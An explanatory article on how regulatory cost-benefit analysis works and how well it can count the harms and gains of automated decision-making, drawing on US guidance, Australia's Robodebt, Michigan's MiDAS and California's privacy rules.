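# Can government cost-benefit analysis count the harms of AI adoption?

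## How does a regulatory impact analysis work?

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by expressing its good and bad effects in money and subtracting the costs from the benefits. Governments use it mainly for regulation. Before an agency adopts a major rule, its staff usually write a regulatory impact analysis, an official document that estimates the effects of the proposed rule and its alternatives. Cost-benefit analysis is the core of that document. In the United States, presidents of both parties have required such analysis since the early 1980s. The United Kingdom and the European Union have their own requirements.

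Agencies developed the method largely on rules about things like smokestacks, car brakes and drinking water, where the main benefits were avoided illnesses and deaths, which economists had learned to price. Governments now face proposals about artificial intelligence (AI), including rules on the software employers use to sort job applicants. This software can harm people who lose work to it or are wrongly rejected, and it may also bring gains, such as quicker or more consistent decisions. Both are hard to price, and whether the standard analysis can count them depends on how analysts build it.

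### The steps, in a worked example

Take a regulator worried about portable electric heaters that tip over and start fires. All the figures below are invented.

The analyst first states the problem, usually a market failure, which is a reason buyers and sellers will not fix it on their own. Here, shoppers cannot tell a risky heater from a safe one, so a maker who adds a safety switch cannot easily charge for it. American guidance also accepts other reasons for a rule, including unfair distribution, privacy and personal freedom.

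The analyst next forecasts what would happen without the rule, which is called the baseline. Suppose shops sell 1 million heaters a year and makers already fit half of them with a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over. A rule requiring the switch would change only the other 500,000, so the analyst may count only the rule's effects on those.

The analyst then lists alternatives. The regulator could require the switch, require a warning label on heaters without the switch, or do nothing, which has a net benefit of zero because it is the baseline.

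The analyst values each effect by people's willingness to pay, which is the most money they would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. Nobody sells a reduction in fire risk separately, so economists infer the figure from surveys or from behaviour, such as the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. Say the switch lowers an owner's chance of a serious burn by 1 in 10,000, and the average buyer would pay $16 for that. Ten thousand buyers would together pay $160,000 to prevent one burn, so the analyst values a burn at $160,000. This figure reflects what many people would pay to reduce a small risk, not what one victim would pay to escape a certain injury. US agencies use the same arithmetic to calculate the "value of a statistical life", about $13 million in recent years.

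Economists could instead ask how much money people would want in order to accept the harm. That figure, willingness to accept, is often higher, partly because income does not cap it. The American guidance treats both measures as valid, but analysts mostly use willingness to pay, which is easier to estimate.

The switch adds $6 to the cost of each heater, and makers must spend $21 million up front to retool their factories. The label costs ten cents, and buyers value its smaller effect on risk at $1. The regulator looks five years ahead.

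Because costs and benefits fall in different years, the analyst discounts future amounts. A dollar next year counts for less than a dollar now because people prefer to have things sooner and money invested today would grow. An amount that arrives *t* years from now is multiplied by 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. The switch yields $10 per heater after its running cost, or $5 million a year. At a rate of 3%, five years of this benefit are worth $22.9 million today rather than $25 million. Subtracting the $21 million for retooling leaves $1.9 million.

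| | Switch | Warning label |
|---|---|---|
| Heaters affected each year | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Benefit per heater | $16 | $1 |
| Cost per heater | $6 | $0.10 |
| Cost at the outset | $21 million | none |
| Net benefit at 2% | $2.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Net benefit at 3% | $1.9 million | $2.1 million |
| Net benefit at 7% | −$0.5 million | $1.8 million |

The usual advice is to pick the option with the largest net benefit. At a 2% discount rate, that is the switch. At 3%, the label has a slightly larger net benefit, and at 7% the switch's costs exceed its benefits, although the assumptions about heaters, fires and buyers are the same at each rate. The baseline affects the result even more. An analyst who forgot it and credited the rule with all 1 million heaters would report a net benefit of nearly $25 million for the switch at 3%.

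Last, the analyst reports the effects that have no price. Under American guidance, the analyst should express an effect in money if possible (a monetised effect), otherwise in numbers (a quantified effect), and otherwise in words. Suppose the switch also spares people worry about an elderly parent who lives alone with a heater, and nobody has estimated what that relief is worth. The analyst can still account for it with break-even analysis, which calculates how large an unpriced benefit must be for the rule to be worth its cost. At a 7% discount rate, the switch's benefits fall $0.5 million short of its costs, or about 24 cents per heater. The regulator must then judge whether peace of mind is worth at least 24 cents to the average buyer, which is far easier than estimating its exact value.

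### Winners, losers and money that changes hands

A positive total does not mean that everyone gains. Suppose heater makers cannot pass on the cost of retooling. At a 2% rate, buyers gain $23.6 million and makers lose $21 million. Buyers could pay the makers $21 million and still be $2.6 million ahead, so the rule passes, even though buyers don't have to pay. Economists call this the compensation test and name it after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

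Its defenders argue that people who lose from one rule tend to gain from others, so a government that always picks the larger total leaves most people better off over time. They add that taxes and benefits can help poor households more cheaply than a safety rule can. Critics answer that losers are seldom compensated and that the same people may lose repeatedly. They also object to measuring benefits by what people would pay. A rich household might pay $30 for the switch and a poor one $5, though a burn hurts both equally, so the total gives the rich household's safety six times the weight. One proposed correction is distributional weights, multipliers that make a dollar count for more when a poorer person gains or loses it.

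A transfer is money that moves from one party to another without using up resources, so it cancels out in the total. If the regulator also put a $2 tax on each of the 500,000 heaters, buyers would lose $1 million a year and the treasury would gain $1 million. Only the tax's side effects would remain in the total, such as staff time spent collecting it, paperwork, and the harm to people who go cold because they put off buying a heater.

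Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, shows that an analysis can omit the main effect of a rule whose whole purpose is a transfer. In 2024 the US Treasury announced measures against a tax-avoidance strategy used by large partnerships and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later proposed to reverse one part of the package, its analysis listed $163 million in saved compliance costs as the only material economic effect. The $100 billion figure covers the whole package, so the two are not directly comparable, but the analysis of the reversal left out lost revenue entirely. Leiserson classifies roughly half of the rules under White House review between 2002 and 2023 as transfer rules, and would exempt them from formal cost-benefit analysis while letting agencies publish whatever analysis they find appropriate.

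Still, there is a good reason for the convention. If analysts counted the tax revenue as a benefit and ignored the taxpayers' loss, any tax, however pointless, would appear to create wealth. Under the 2003 American guidance, agencies report transfers separately and describe who gains and who loses. How much this helps depends on whether decision-makers read that information as well as the total.

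### Who writes the analysis and who checks it

In the United States, the agency proposing a rule writes the analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the draft and can send it back. For decades OIRA did not review rules from independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, whose heads the president could not freely dismiss. President Trump extended review to them in February 2025 through Executive Order 14215, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) set out their new duties. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule. OMB has since set presumptive limits of 28 or 14 days for deregulatory proposals, depending on complexity, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*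 (2025).

British departments write their own impact assessments too, following the Treasury's appraisal manual, the *Green Book*. Under the framework that ministers adopted in 2023, the Regulatory Policy Committee, a panel of outside experts, publishes an opinion on the quality of the evidence for larger measures but cannot block a measure.

The European Commission drafts EU laws and assesses its own proposals. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews each draft assessment, and the Commission normally has to revise a draft that gets a negative opinion. The European Parliament and the member states may then rewrite the proposal heavily, but they rarely commission a new analysis of the final law.

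### Employment, equity and dignity in the executive orders

Two executive orders still in force set the framework for regulatory impact analysis in the United States. One is Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in September 1993 to replace an order of President Reagan's. Clinton kept Reagan's goal of maximising net benefits but widened the term "net benefits" to include "distributive impacts; and equity", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Language in Regulatory Executive Orders*.

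For the largest rules, the order requires agencies to assess costs such as harm to the economy and private markets, "including productivity, employment, and competitiveness" (Regulation Writers, *Executive Order 12866*, with the February 2025 amendments). The list of benefits includes "the elimination or reduction of discrimination or bias" but not employment. An agency must therefore look for jobs that its rule would destroy, but it has no equally explicit instruction to look for jobs that the rule would save. Both lists are open-ended, so an agency may still count saved jobs.

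President Obama's Executive Order 13563, of January 2011, added human dignity to the values agencies may consider. The order directs agencies to quantify costs and benefits as accurately as possible (Federal Register, 2011). Where appropriate and lawful, each agency also "may consider (and discuss qualitatively)" values that are hard or impossible to quantify, "including equity, human dignity, fairness, and distributive impacts". Because considering these values is optional, an agency that does not mention dignity has not broken the order.

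### Circular A-4

The executive orders leave the method to OMB, which sets it out in Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on regulatory impact analysis. OMB issued the first version on 17 September 2003. John Graham, who then ran OIRA, explained in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (Graham, 2004) that it took effect for proposed rules at the start of 2004 and for final rules a year later. It applied to economically significant rules, generally those with an effect on the economy of $100 million a year or more. Agencies were to discount at both 3% and 7%, concentrate on effects inside the United States, and describe separately how costs and benefits fell on different groups.

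The 2003 text stood for twenty years. Cordes (2026), one of eight outside experts who reviewed the draft of its successor, argues that by 2023 research on the method had advanced enough to justify a substantial update. President Biden ordered one, and OMB published the draft on 6 April 2023. Hay and Xie (2023) compare that draft with the 2003 text in *Circular A-4*. OMB issued the final version that November, replacing the two old discount rates with a default of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that OMB also kept two contested recommendations from the draft, that analysts use distributional weights and that they take a global point of view on a rule's effects.

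Agencies had little time to use the new version, which governed proposed rules from March 2024 and most final rules only from January 2025. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw it, and the 2003 text was back in place in February. (Robinson, in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, dates the withdrawal to January, the month of the order.) In April the budget director also revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, the companion document on federal spending programmes, and restored the 1992 version, with its standard discount rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

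OMB appears to have issued no new Circular A-4 since then, so as of December 2026 agencies still seem to follow the 2003 text. Graham and Noe (2026) expect some of the Biden-era changes to return in modified form, though both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush and acknowledge that this may bias them.

### Rules about AI and an agency's own use of it

These requirements apply only to rules. A regulator that requires employers to tell applicants that software has screened them is governing how others use AI, and such a rule can trigger the full analysis if its effects are large enough. A benefits office that buys software to screen its own claimants is usually not making a rule, and Executive Order 12866 also excludes rules "limited to agency organization, management, or personnel matters". The office would need to make a rule only if it also changed, for example, what claimants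 must prove or how they may appeal.

Federal agencies' own use of AI falls mainly under management memos instead. OMB issued two in April 2025, one on using AI and one on buying it. National Law Review's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* (2025) describes their purpose as rapid and responsible adoption. If officials run a cost-benefit analysis of a purchase, they follow Circular A-94, and OIRA does not review the result as it would a rule.

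The distinction also affects whether a harm counts as a cost or, when prevented, as a benefit. In the analysis of a rule that restrains employers' software, the wrongful rejections that the rule prevents count as a benefit, and any speed or accuracy that employers give up counts as a cost. If anyone analyzes a benefits office's plan to adopt such software, wrongful refusals count as a cost and the speed counts as a benefit.

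## What does a standard analysis miss when an agency automates decisions?

Suppose the benefits office goes ahead with the purchase and someone does run a cost-benefit analysis. The figures here are invented. The software takes over eligibility checks and saves $60 million a year in administration, net of the cost of the software and of staff to handle appeals. Each year it also wrongly stops $2,000 of benefits for each of 20,000 eligible households, $40 million in total. All the households appeal. Each appeal takes 15 hours, which the analyst values at $20 an hour, so the appeals cost the households $6 million a year.

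| Effect | Size per year | What the analyst enters |
|---|---|---|
| Administration saved | $60 million | +$60 million |
| Benefits wrongly stopped | $40 million | 0 |
| Households' time spent appealing | $6 million | −$6 million |
| Stigma, arbitrary treatment, no explanation, lost trust | unknown | nothing |
| Net benefit | | +$54 million |

An analyst who follows standard practice would report a gain of $54 million a year. The arithmetic is correct, but it counts the claimants' largest financial loss as zero.

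### The example line by line

The $60 million counts in full because it measures real resources. The caseworkers' hours and office space once used for manual checks can now be used for something else, provided the caseworkers find other work.

An agency can also record a saving when it has only moved the work to somebody else. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes how Indiana replaced caseworker interviews with online forms, a telephone line and a call centre. Applicants entered their own details and faxed their documents, and denials rose by 50%. *Dispelling Myths of AI and Efficiency* (Chen, 2025) puts the rise at 54% over three years and notes that the state cancelled the $1 billion contract. Both papers rely on the writer Virginia Eubanks, and neither separates wrongful denials from correct ones. Applicants' unpaid hours don't appear in an agency's budget, but a cost-benefit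 analyst should count them. If a million claimants of the invented office each spent an extra hour on forms, valued at the same $20, that would cancel a third of the $60 million.

The $40 million counts as zero in a standard analysis because it is a transfer, in which each household loses $2,000 and the treasury gains the same amount. If an analyst counted only the treasury's gain, refusing every household would look like the best policy.

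Still, cancelling transfers has some odd results. The total is $54 million whether all 20,000 households win their appeals and get their money back or all of them lose. If the appeal form is so difficult that nobody completes it, the $6 million disappears and the total rises to $60 million. The 1992 version of Circular A-94, the American guidance on spending programmes, also estimates that each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy an extra 25 cents, because taxes discourage some work and investment. It does not require this adjustment for projects justified by their cost savings, so the office could ignore it. An analyst who applied it to the wrongly withheld $40 million would record a benefit of $10 million.

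One could object that an unlawful gain should not offset the victim's loss. Economists call the question of whose gains and losses count "standing". The British Home Office includes the value of stolen property in its estimates of the cost of crime, although a theft is strictly a transfer from victim to thief. If the analyst ignored the agency's gain from money it had no right to keep, the total would fall to $14 million. Defenders of the convention can reply that the agency is not a thief, since the money stays in public funds and pays for something, perhaps other people's benefits. The same is true of a tax collected from the wrong person, yet governments refund those taxes. Distributional weights would also change this line, because the households are poorer than the average taxpayer.

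The $6 million counts because an hour spent on an appeal is an hour not spent at work or with family. Analysts often base the value of time on wages, so a low-paid person's hour tends to count for less. The figure also leaves out what happens after the money stops. Some households will fall behind on rent or put off medical treatment. Evictions and hospital visits use up real resources, so the analyst may count them even though the $2,000 cancels out. But the analyst needs to know what happened to the wrongly refused households, and an office that thinks its refusals were correct has no reason to find out.

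### Priced, cancelled and absent harms

The same sorting works for automated decisions generally. Some harms already have a dollar value. If a driverless car injures someone, the analyst can use the values that transport agencies have applied to road safety for decades. Fraud losses are also measured in dollars, and analysts commonly treat them as a cost, as the Home Office does with theft. Lost time has an hourly value. When a system's main dangers are of this kind, the analysis is much like the one for the heaters, and its quality depends mostly on the data.

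Other harms from automated decisions cancel out in the total, as wrongful benefit denials do. When lending software overcharges a borrower, the lender gains what the borrower loses. When hiring software rejects the better of two applicants, one person loses a wage that the other receives, so the total falls only by the employer's loss from hiring the weaker candidate. That loss can be small even when the mistake changes the rejected person's life.

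The total also leaves out harms such as being treated as a suspected cheat or getting a refusal that nobody can explain. No market sets a price for these harms, and researchers have seldom tried to estimate one. They come from how an office reaches its decisions as well as from what it decides. A claimant whom the software correctly refuses without giving a reason is still harmed, even though the money went where the law says it should. The harms could therefore affect everyone the software assesses, not just the 20,000 households in the example.

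Most of the British public is uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives, according to survey evidence in Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*. In one national survey, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable. Such answers don't show how strongly people object, let alone how much they would pay to avoid these decisions. Lost trust is even harder to value because its effects appear later and elsewhere. If it leads eligible families to stop applying, a standard analysis counts their unclaimed benefits as another transfer.

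The analysis can still include these harms. Circular A-4 asks agencies to describe in words the effects they cannot put a dollar value on, and some of these harms can be quantified. But describing them does not change the $54 million.

### Accuracy, speed and human error

The software should be compared with the baseline, in which human caseworkers also refuse people who qualify, but the example has so far assumed an office that makes no mistakes. Suppose staff had been wrongly refusing 30,000 households a year. The software would then cut wrongful refusals by a third, restoring $20 million to people entitled to it and saving 150,000 hours of appeals, worth $3 million. The $20 million would again cancel out, and the standard total would be $63 million. The analyst would also have no figure for the relief of the 10,000 families who no longer have to fight for their money, or for the benefit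 to claimants who would rather fill in a form than face a hostile official, so the analysis can miss AI's benefits as easily as its harms.

Speed is easier to count. If software answers in a day instead of the six weeks staff took, claimants spend less time chasing the office, and some avoid an eviction or a high-interest loan. These benefits are real, and critics who want analysts to trace the consequences of wrongful refusals should want the same for quick approvals.

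Whether software is more accurate than officials has to be measured. Researchers have studied this closely in bail decisions, partly because courts record whether defendants turn up. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and were eligible for release before trial. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss court, using information such as the charge and the criminal record. In their simulations, an algorithm that jailed as many people as the judges did would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released then missed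 court.

Such a study is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers could partly solve this problem because cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail too, until it was as strict as the other judges. The outcomes of everyone still free were known, and the algorithm still did better than the judges.

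Later research supports a narrower claim. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, reexamined New York's bail decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. By that estimate, letting an algorithm decide the cases where those mistakes occur would improve on the judges' decisions, but this doesn't show that an algorithm should decide every case.

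*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a less favourable result from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court showed the judge a computed risk score in randomly chosen cases. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, and following the score alone would generally have been worse. The Wisconsin score is a simple points system based on nine facts about a defendant, while the New York algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of cases, so the two results can both be right. Chen cites a news report of the Wisconsin trial as evidence that AI predicts reoffending worse than judges do, but the two results suggest that an agency cannot assume one system is as accurate as another.

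If the New York result holds even in part, fewer people could be jailed. That would save jail costs and let defendants keep earning, and an analyst can price both. The freedom of those who stay out of jail is harder to price, and it may be the largest benefit.

Chen's more basic objection is that treating efficiency as the main test of government pushes aside values such as equality and universal provision. The net-benefit total does leave those values out. But the objection is less persuasive as a reason to drop the analysis, since somebody still has to ask how many mistakes the present system makes and what the alternatives are.

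### Australia's Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated scheme that the Australian government ran between 2015 and 2019 to find welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The scheme took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to prove that their reports were correct, and demanded money back if they did not.

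Averaging income over the year would wrongly flag a student who earned A$26,000 between July and December, then had no work and claimed benefits until June. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so the student's income would average A$1,000 a fortnight, and each truthful report of zero from January onwards would look like A$1,000 of hidden income. Australian law assessed benefits on what people earned in each fortnight so that they could get help when they had no work.

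Automation had considerable financial appeal. The department told the Parliament of Australia that it had found about 1,080,000 discrepancies in three years of tax data. An official estimate from 2014 was that it had enough staff to review about 30,000 of the highest-risk cases a year. iTnews' *DHS discovers $1.7bn in welfare fraud through data matching* reports that officials told a Senate hearing that, until recently, the debts would have cost more to pursue than they would bring in. A brief prepared for ministers in January 2015 proposed 866,857 interventions over four years and forecast gross savings of A$1.2 billion. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the brief and much of the related correspondence.

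That forecast was a budget estimate. The benefits office in the invented example saves $60 million by using fewer resources, but most of Robodebt's A$1.2 billion was to come from recipients, so it was a transfer. A cost-benefit analyst would have offset the government's gain against the recipients' loss, leaving the cost of running the scheme, some saving in staff time per case, and whatever value there is in recovering money that people really did owe. Officials also presented the scheme as deregulation because it would require less paperwork from recipients and employers. Yet a recipient who wanted to avoid the averaged figure had to produce fortnightly details of earnings going back as far as 2010. A proper analysis would have counted much of that saving as a cost in claimants' time.

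A standard analysis, honestly applied, would have removed the main attraction of Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it would not have recorded the main harm or made up for the information officials withheld. An internal memo from December 2014 recorded that income averaging raised the debts by 13%. Around the same time, policy and legal staff in the department responsible for welfare law advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department during the preparation of the proposal, and that a second had misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared the four other people referred to it.

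In July 2023, the prime minister said the scheme had raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against some 526,000 people (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, put the total slightly lower, at A$1.73 billion against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. The committee also found that the scheme had made people less willing to deal with or trust government services.

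In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported that the Robodebt scheme had cost A$971.4 million to set up, run and wind back and had saved A$406.2 million, a net loss to the government of A$565.2 million. The commission referred to the "unreality" of the scheme's projected savings. These figures also cover only the government's budget. In a cost-benefit analysis, the A$406.2 million would cancel out, because the government's savings were losses to welfare recipients. Nearly the whole A$971.4 million would remain as a loss, less any compensation that the figure includes.

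The commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them. The commissioner wrote that the wider costs to society were real but that "their measurement is more subjective", and did not try to measure them. The inquiry had strong reason to count the harm and produced a 900-page report, yet it left the harm without a figure, as an ordinary analyst would have done before the scheme began.

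Court settlements over Robodebt give some indication of the size of the harm. The first included A$112 million in compensation, and more than half the recipients got less than A$300 each, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The compensation is a transfer, so it would cancel out in a cost-benefit total. It is also only a rough guide to the harm, because a settlement depends on what each side expects to happen at trial and on what evidence has emerged. The first settlement did not take account of evidence that the royal commission uncovered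 later.

Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) said officials should document the sources and assumptions behind any forecast of savings from checks on claimants. Such a record would have made it possible to challenge the scheme's A$1.2 billion forecast. For automated decisions, the Commission recommended a clear route to a review, a plain explanation of how the process works, and published rules and algorithms that outside experts can inspect. These measures address arbitrary treatment and missing explanations, which a better forecast would have done little to fix.

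### Michigan's fraud findings

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Claimants it flagged could face penalties of four times the disputed sum. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. A fuller review of 40,195 such cases found that 85% were wrong. These percentages are shares of the fraud findings, not of all claims, and don't measure how much real fraud the system missed. Staff had played some part in the decision in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong.

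## How did California cost its rules on automated decisions?

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency had to estimate the costs and benefits of rules on how businesses use automated decisions. Voters had created the agency in November 2020 through a law that told it to write rules on 21 subjects, including people's right to find out about automated decisions and to refuse them.

The agency's 2024 draft applied to private businesses, mainly those with yearly revenue above about $28 million or large holdings of personal data. A business would have to notify people before it used automated decisionmaking technology for "significant decisions", such as those about loans, homes, jobs or medical care. People could ask how the software had reached its result. They could also opt out, with exceptions, such as when the business let them appeal to a human. The draft also covered monitoring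 workers and students, targeted advertising, and training some AI systems.

California requires a regulatory impact analysis when a rule's costs and benefits together exceed $50 million in a year. The agency hired outside economists to write it. Their report, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), analysed the rules on automated decisions together with annual cybersecurity audits, written assessments of the privacy risks of using personal data, and updates to older privacy rules. It estimated that the whole package would cost $3.5 billion in 2027, its first year, and bring $1.5 billion in benefits.

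| Part of the package | First-year cost | First-year benefit in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $1.5 billion, jointly with risk assessments |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | counted with the audits |
| Automated decisionmaking technology | $835 million | no estimate |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $369 million | no estimate |

### What businesses would pay

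The economists tried to count only the cost of work that existing law did not already require. A full risk assessment can take several employees months, but they counted 120 hours per business at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. They reasoned that laws against unfair business practices already required firms to think about harm to consumers. They also assigned no cost to the draft's ban on using personal data where the privacy risks outweigh the benefits, arguing that such uses were already unlawful.

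The $835 million estimate for automated decisions depends on two guesses. The economists assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, costing $21,874 to $32,810 at $91.14 an hour. They estimated these hours themselves by comparing the task with the audits and risk assessments, for which they had consulted industry experts.

They also had no data on how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law used software in ways the draft covered. They estimated the cost at 25%, 50% and 100% of businesses and averaged the results, which amounts to assuming 58%. Their ranges imply a first-year cost of about $290 million to $1.7 billion. A month earlier, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic Assessment* had given a preliminary figure of $1.43 billion, on the assumption that every business was covered. After the first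 year, the economists expected costs of $125 million to $250 million a year.

### Seven cybercrimes

Every benefit with a dollar value came from a fall in cybercrime. Behnke and colleagues started from the losses that Californians reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023 from seven crimes: fraud through hijacked business email, corporate data breaches, identity theft, SIM swapping (taking over a victim's phone number), ransomware, botnets and malware. They extended the past growth to project reported losses of $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036 if the state did nothing.

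Many victims never report a crime. The FBI had found that about 20% of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, told the police, and the economists applied that rate to all seven crimes, which multiplied the losses by five. Finally, they assumed that audits and risk assessments would prevent 12.6% of the total. For 2036 the sum is

$105.2 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion.

The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey of organisations that had suffered data breaches. Those with serious failures to comply with security regulations lost $5.05 million per breach, 12.6% more than average. The economists used this gap to estimate the effect of the new rules and called it conservative. But the survey compared different organisations under existing rules, and firms that break regulations may be careless in other ways that an audit would not fix. The gap also concerns the cost of data breaches, whereas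 most of the projected losses in the early years came from email fraud.

The economists also used a higher number of businesses for the benefits than for the costs. For the benefits, they assumed that all 52,326 would carry out risk assessments, while for the costs they used the average of their three guesses, about 30,500. The higher number raises the estimated benefits, which grow with the number of businesses. Audits alone, at 25,167 businesses, would prevent $734 million of losses in 2027. Adding the risk assessments doubles that figure and costs about a tenth as much as the audits.

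### The benefits in words

Behnke and colleagues found no data to quantify the benefits of the rules on automated decisions, so they described the benefits in words. People would know when software was making a decision about them and could opt out or ask for an explanation. Employers would check whether their hiring software discriminated, which might bring a more diverse workforce, higher productivity and lower staff turnover. Lending, housing and employment would become less unequal, and people who escaped discrimination would have better health. Consumers who opted out would see fewer advertisements from low-quality sellers and could avoid prices set from their personal profiles. Businesses would have better data.

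Some of these gains, such as lower prices for shoppers who opt out, are largely transfers. For others, the economists could have looked for a figure that wasn't in dollars, such as the number of job applications software rejects in a year. They put the number of consumers affected at 39,128,162, the entire population of the state.

The agency had warned of this imbalance in its preliminary estimates. It cited an analysis by Colorado's attorney general, which found that the costs of new privacy restrictions tend to be immediate and easy to quantify, while the benefits come later and are harder to measure. California law does not require agencies to put a dollar value on benefits, though the state's standard form for new rules encourages them to.

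Leaving out a dollar value for the benefits of the rules on automated decisions still affected the comparison with other options. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, completed in August 2025, lists a stricter alternative that would have put more businesses under all three sets of requirements. It would have cost $19.6 billion over ten years and produced $186 billion in benefits, while the original draft would have produced the same benefits for $9.7 billion. The comparison therefore gave no value to the stricter version's extra protection against automated decisions. Taken alone, the rules on automated decisions had costs and no measured benefits, and they passed because the savings from reduced cybercrime covered those costs. Break-even analysis would at least have given officials a figure to judge the unpriced benefits against.

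### The job forecasts

The economists entered these costs and savings into a model of the state's economy. In the first year, the $3.5 billion cost reduced profits, which led investment to fall by $31 billion. Output fell by $50 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs, compared with the baseline. Later, the savings from reduced cybercrime outweighed the costs. Households and firms had more to spend, and about half of the extra money went to services that employ many people.

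The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviews these analyses, cited forecasts of up to 126,000 jobs lost in 2030 and 241,000 gained in 2036. The privacy agency later put the gain at 233,000. The job forecasts are based on compliance costs and cybercrime. The economists did not estimate whether the right to refuse automated decisions would slow how quickly software replaces workers. They also counted jobs without putting a value on what workers lose when they lose a job.

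The department generally agreed with the method but found problems in the results:

- The economists reported that the change in state tax revenue would stay between −0.13% and 0.3%. Since the forecast gain in 2036 was about $6 billion, that implied a state revenue of roughly $2 trillion. The department put the real share at 2% to 3%.
- From 2017 to 2023 the state's economic output averaged 16 times its tax revenue. The forecast changes in the two were in a ratio of about 10 to 1 until 2031 and 46 to 1 by 2036, and the department asked why.
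- The economists had called the initial effect on investment small, though it was a fall of 5.5% in 2027. Investment then rose by nearly 36% by 2036, including in industries that the rules did not touch.
- The department wanted job effects by industry, since the losses would fall heavily on higher earners in information and professional services.

Its letter contained no criticism of the cybercrime forecast behind the later gains or of the missing benefits of the rules on automated decisions.

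### The Chamber of Commerce's arithmetic

The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, commissioned its own review. Genest and Williams (2024), in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, argued that the economists had made an arithmetical error in projecting cybercrime. To find the yearly growth of each crime, Behnke and colleagues had used this formula:

growth rate = (last year's losses − first year's losses) ÷ first year's losses ÷ number of years

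For business email fraud, the formula gave 44.77% a year. Multiplied by the eight years the economists counted, that means losses rose by 358%, so every $100 lost in 2016 had become $458 by 2023. There is nothing wrong with this as a simple average, provided the analyst then adds the same dollar amount each year. But if losses grow by 44.77% of the previous year's figure, $100 becomes about $1,330 after seven years, nearly three times what happened. The rate that turns $100 into $458 in seven years is the seventh root of 4.58, minus one, or 24.3%. (The data cover eight years but only seven intervals between them.)

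The economists did compound their rates. Their projected losses rise 44-fold between 2027 and 2036, and adding the same dollar amount each year at the rates they calculated could not produce that increase. So Genest and Williams are right about the error. With corrected rates, they projected reported losses of $9.2 billion in 2036 instead of $105.2 billion.

They then made a smaller error themselves, putting the corrected saving for 2036 at $6.7 billion, when $9.2 billion divided by 0.20 and multiplied by 0.126 is $5.8 billion. The table compares the published figures with a recalculation that changes only the growth rates. Some of the published figures come from the summary that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) sent to the Department of Finance.

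| | Cost | Benefits as published | Benefits with corrected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion | about $0.8 billion |
| 2030 | $0.8 billion | $5.1 billion | about $1.5 billion |
| 2036 | about $0.5 billion | $66.3 billion | about $5.8 billion |
| Ten years | $9.7 billion | $186 billion | about $26 billion |

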